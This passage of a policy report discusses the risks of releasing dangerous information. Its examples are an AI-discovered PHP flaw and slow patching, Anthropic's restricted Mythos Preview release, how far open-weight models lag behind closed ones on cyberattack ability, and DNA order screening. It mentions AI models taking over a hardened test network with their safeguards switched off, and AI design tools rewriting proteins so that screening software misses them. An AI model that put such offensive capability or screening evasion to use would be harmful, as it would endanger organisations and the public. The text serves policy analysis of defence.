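### Servers that have no fix to install

The gap between releasing a fix and installing it was much wider in October 2026. Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026) credits OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol with finding critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind about 70 per cent of websites. The flaws could let an attacker run code on a web server. The PHP Foundation, which has one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors, had known of the underlying problem for two years.

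The foundation released fixes on 21 October. Nearly a week later, about 11.2 million PHP services had a fixed version and 32.5 million were still vulnerable, according to Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026). Owners had updated about 4.3 million services on each of the first two days after the release. IT-Administrator's *PHP2Shell* reported that by the following Monday they were updating only about 346,000 a day. At that rate, the 8.8 million services that could switch to a finished update would take another 25 days. Most of the other vulnerable services ran versions so old that the foundation no longer issues finished updates for them, only source code that a programmer would have to build in.

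These figures probably overstate the danger, because some suppliers repair PHP without changing its version number. SC Media's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* found no public reports of a successful attack on a real organisation by 26 October, although one monitoring group had recorded more than 50,000 attempts. That is encouraging, but five days is too short a period to rule out serious harm, since WannaCry came four weeks after EternalBlue leaked.

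### A head start for defenders

When a new AI model can find software flaws, its developer can let defenders use it first. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting such flaws. It gave about 50 organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, access to the model to repair their software. On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 more organisations and predicted that many other companies would have comparable models within six to twelve months (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

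How long the head start lasts depends on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated this lag in July by matching each open model with an older closed model that scored about the same, then comparing their release dates. The open model GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released four months earlier on 70 short hacking tasks, and one released seven months earlier on simulated attacks against whole networks. The lag was four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

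If the same lag applied to Mythos Preview, an open-weight equivalent would have appeared between August and November 2026. But AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open models would match Mythos Preview's unusually large jump. Kimi K3 did not match it. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out four days before Moonshot published the weights. Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, gives the model's overall score as 32.2 per cent, against an average of 76.2 per cent for leading American models.

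The next candidate was GLM-5.3, which Z.AI published in August. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's analysis for Epoch AI, puts it level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. That would be January or February, before Mythos Preview existed.

Developers can also lengthen the lag on purpose. Moonshot says it removed hacking material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro. In The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company reports that the model scored 81.0 per cent on an in-house hacking test, compared with 90.5 per cent for a similar version without these measures. Nobody outside Moonshot has confirmed the scores, and the filtered model still beat its predecessor, so the extra time may be short.

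### What defenders repaired in that time

Large companies used the head start well. By 22 May Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version using an older model.

Open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, did much worse. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 such projects itself and had reported 530 serious flaws to their maintainers by the same date. The maintainers had fixed 75 of them. Anthropic said it was still early in the 90-day period and that it expected many more fixes soon. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, found the low number suspicious and complained that Anthropic would not release the details.

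The later figures support his doubts about the repairs, though not those about the flaws. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) tracked Anthropic's public ledger, which by 2 November listed 37,966 findings of all kinds and 217 fixes. Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 of those findings and 15 of the fixes in the previous eight weeks.

VulnCheck sells information about software flaws and has criticised the project from the start, but anyone can look up the ledger's totals. The totals seem to leave out the partners' own software, so Mozilla's 271 repairs would not count. They also miss some open-source fixes, since VulnCheck traced 442 officially catalogued flaws to Anthropic, about twice the number marked as fixed. Some findings were wrong, and the maintainers of the widely used program curl rejected 19 of 34 reports. Even if the true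 number of fixes were several times higher, most of the findings would still be unfixed.

Too few people are available to check reports and write repairs. The team behind OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, told Infosecurity Magazine that its security inbox had gone from about nine messages a month to about 70 (*How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*). Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. The American government and several industry groups have since started schemes to help them. A developer planning another restricted release would do well to pay for repairs from the first day, and to consider how many fixes have been installed, as well as how much time has passed, when deciding whether to widen access.

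Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, doubts that the head start mattered so much. He had argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally published the weights of Mythos Preview, because there would have been more attacks but no new kinds of attack. After the PHP flaws and other serious disclosures that October, Lambert (2026) largely stood by this claim in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, though he admitted to being nervous.

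His main evidence was that GLM-5.3 had reached the level of Mythos Preview and had been public for over a month without much visible harm. If Barry's estimate is right, GLM-5.3 had not reached that level, and the claim is still untested. Attackers certainly use open models. Ding and Anderson report that, according to the security company CrowdStrike, hackers used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries.

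Meanwhile, closed models have become better at cyberattacks. AISI built a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. A typical run with GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost 168 dollars. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no staff or AI responded to the attack, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than intended. Real companies with a good security team should be harder to break into. But OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September, so if open-weight models lag by four to seven months, an equivalent would arrive between January and April 2027.

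### Controlling what else a user needs

Using released information often takes equipment or materials, which gives officials a second chance to intervene.

To run a model at a useful speed, its weights have to fit into the memory of specialised chips, or accelerators. A common one, Nvidia's H100, has 80 gigabytes. Kimi K3's 1.4 terabytes of weights therefore need

1,400 / 80 = 17.5,

or at least 18 accelerators, plus some room for the text the model is working on. Few people own 18, but many companies rent them out. At an illustrative three dollars an hour each, they would cost 54 dollars an hour. Storing each number in two bits instead of four would halve the requirement to nine, at some cost in quality, and smaller models need fewer still. Customers of a hosting service don't need any. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about 46 dollars with GLM-5.2 and 1.19 dollars with DeepSeek's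 V4-Pro, at the developers' own prices.

The American rule of November 2026 on renting chips to Chinese companies applies only above a threshold of about 42 times the number of H100s needed to run Kimi K3, so it hardly affects anyone running a released model. Lowering the threshold to 18 H100s would cover thousands of ordinary businesses. Limits on chips can still restrict how many attacks a group runs at once.

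Biology offers a better place to intervene, because someone has to turn a published genome into physical DNA before it can infect anyone, and most laboratories order their DNA from specialist companies. Companies that screen orders compare each requested sequence with a list of dangerous viruses, bacteria and toxins, and check who the customer is. If a sequence matches, staff ask what it is for and can refuse the order. Screening adds to the protection that tacit knowledge gives, and it works whether the buyer got the sequence from a journal, a database or an AI model.

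Screening of DNA orders is incomplete. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group formed in 2009 whose members promise to screen, has long estimated that they hold about 80 per cent of the world's gene synthesis capacity. A buyer needs only one willing supplier, so the other 20 per cent matters more than its size suggests. Members can also miss dangerous orders. In 2023, with the FBI's approval, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology placed disguised orders for pieces of the 1918 influenza virus with 38 suppliers, and 36 sent them.

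Governments have mostly relied on persuasion. A 2024 US policy required federally funded researchers to buy DNA only from suppliers that screen orders, but a presidential order in May 2025 directed officials to revise or replace it. Britain's 2024 guidance is voluntary. In most countries, private buyers can still lawfully use suppliers that don't screen. Some laboratories can make short pieces of DNA on their own machines, so manufacturers would need to build checks into those machines.

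Screening software also needs repairs. In October 2025 researchers at Microsoft reported that AI design tools could rewrite dangerous proteins so that the software missed many of them. After its makers updated it, the software caught about 97 per cent of the versions most likely to work. This update was far easier to install than the one for EternalBlue because only a limited number of companies run such software. A law that makes every DNA supplier screen orders can therefore give more protection than tracking down copies of a sequence, and it still helps if it is passed after the release.

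### Waiting for the information to lose its value

EternalBlue becomes less useful as people replace old computers, but this happens slowly. About 1.6 million online services still use a version of PHP from 2019. If the number of vulnerable PHP services halved every year, 32 million would fall to one million after five years, which would still leave an attacker plenty of targets.

Published weights keep all the capabilities they had at release. They become less dangerous only as fast as people strengthen the systems they could be used to attack.

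Some published information becomes more dangerous with time. Scientists published the smallpox genome in the 1990s, when most adults had been vaccinated. Countries had stopped routine vaccination by about 1980, so most people born since then have no protection, and the same sequence could now do more harm. Government vaccine stockpiles reduce the danger, but the vaccine has to reach people quickly enough.

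### Releases that nobody can counter

None of these measures works on a message already sent to another star. The message does not pass through a host that could block it, nobody on Earth controls the listener's equipment, and Earth cannot move out of the way. People can keep an accurate public record of when each message left, in which direction and how strongly, so that later generations know when to listen. The Sónar Calling message of 2017, for example, will reach Luyten's Star around 2030, and no reply could arrive before 2042. The record would cost almost nothing, but it would only warn people.

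Defenders can respond to a new disease, but perhaps not in time. Chinese scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and Moderna settled its vaccine's design within days. The first fully tested vaccines were not approved until December, by which time more than 1.5 million people had died according to official counts. Testing, manufacturing and distribution took nearly all of that time, much as installing fixes takes most of the time needed to secure software. If somebody published a workable method for making a comparable virus, and a reader used it within weeks, a vaccine would come too late for the first wave.

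The defences that could help sooner don't depend on knowing which virus is coming. Good masks, cleaner indoor air and sewage testing for unfamiliar viruses would help against almost any airborne disease. They take years to buy and install, so a government has to start before it knows of any particular release.
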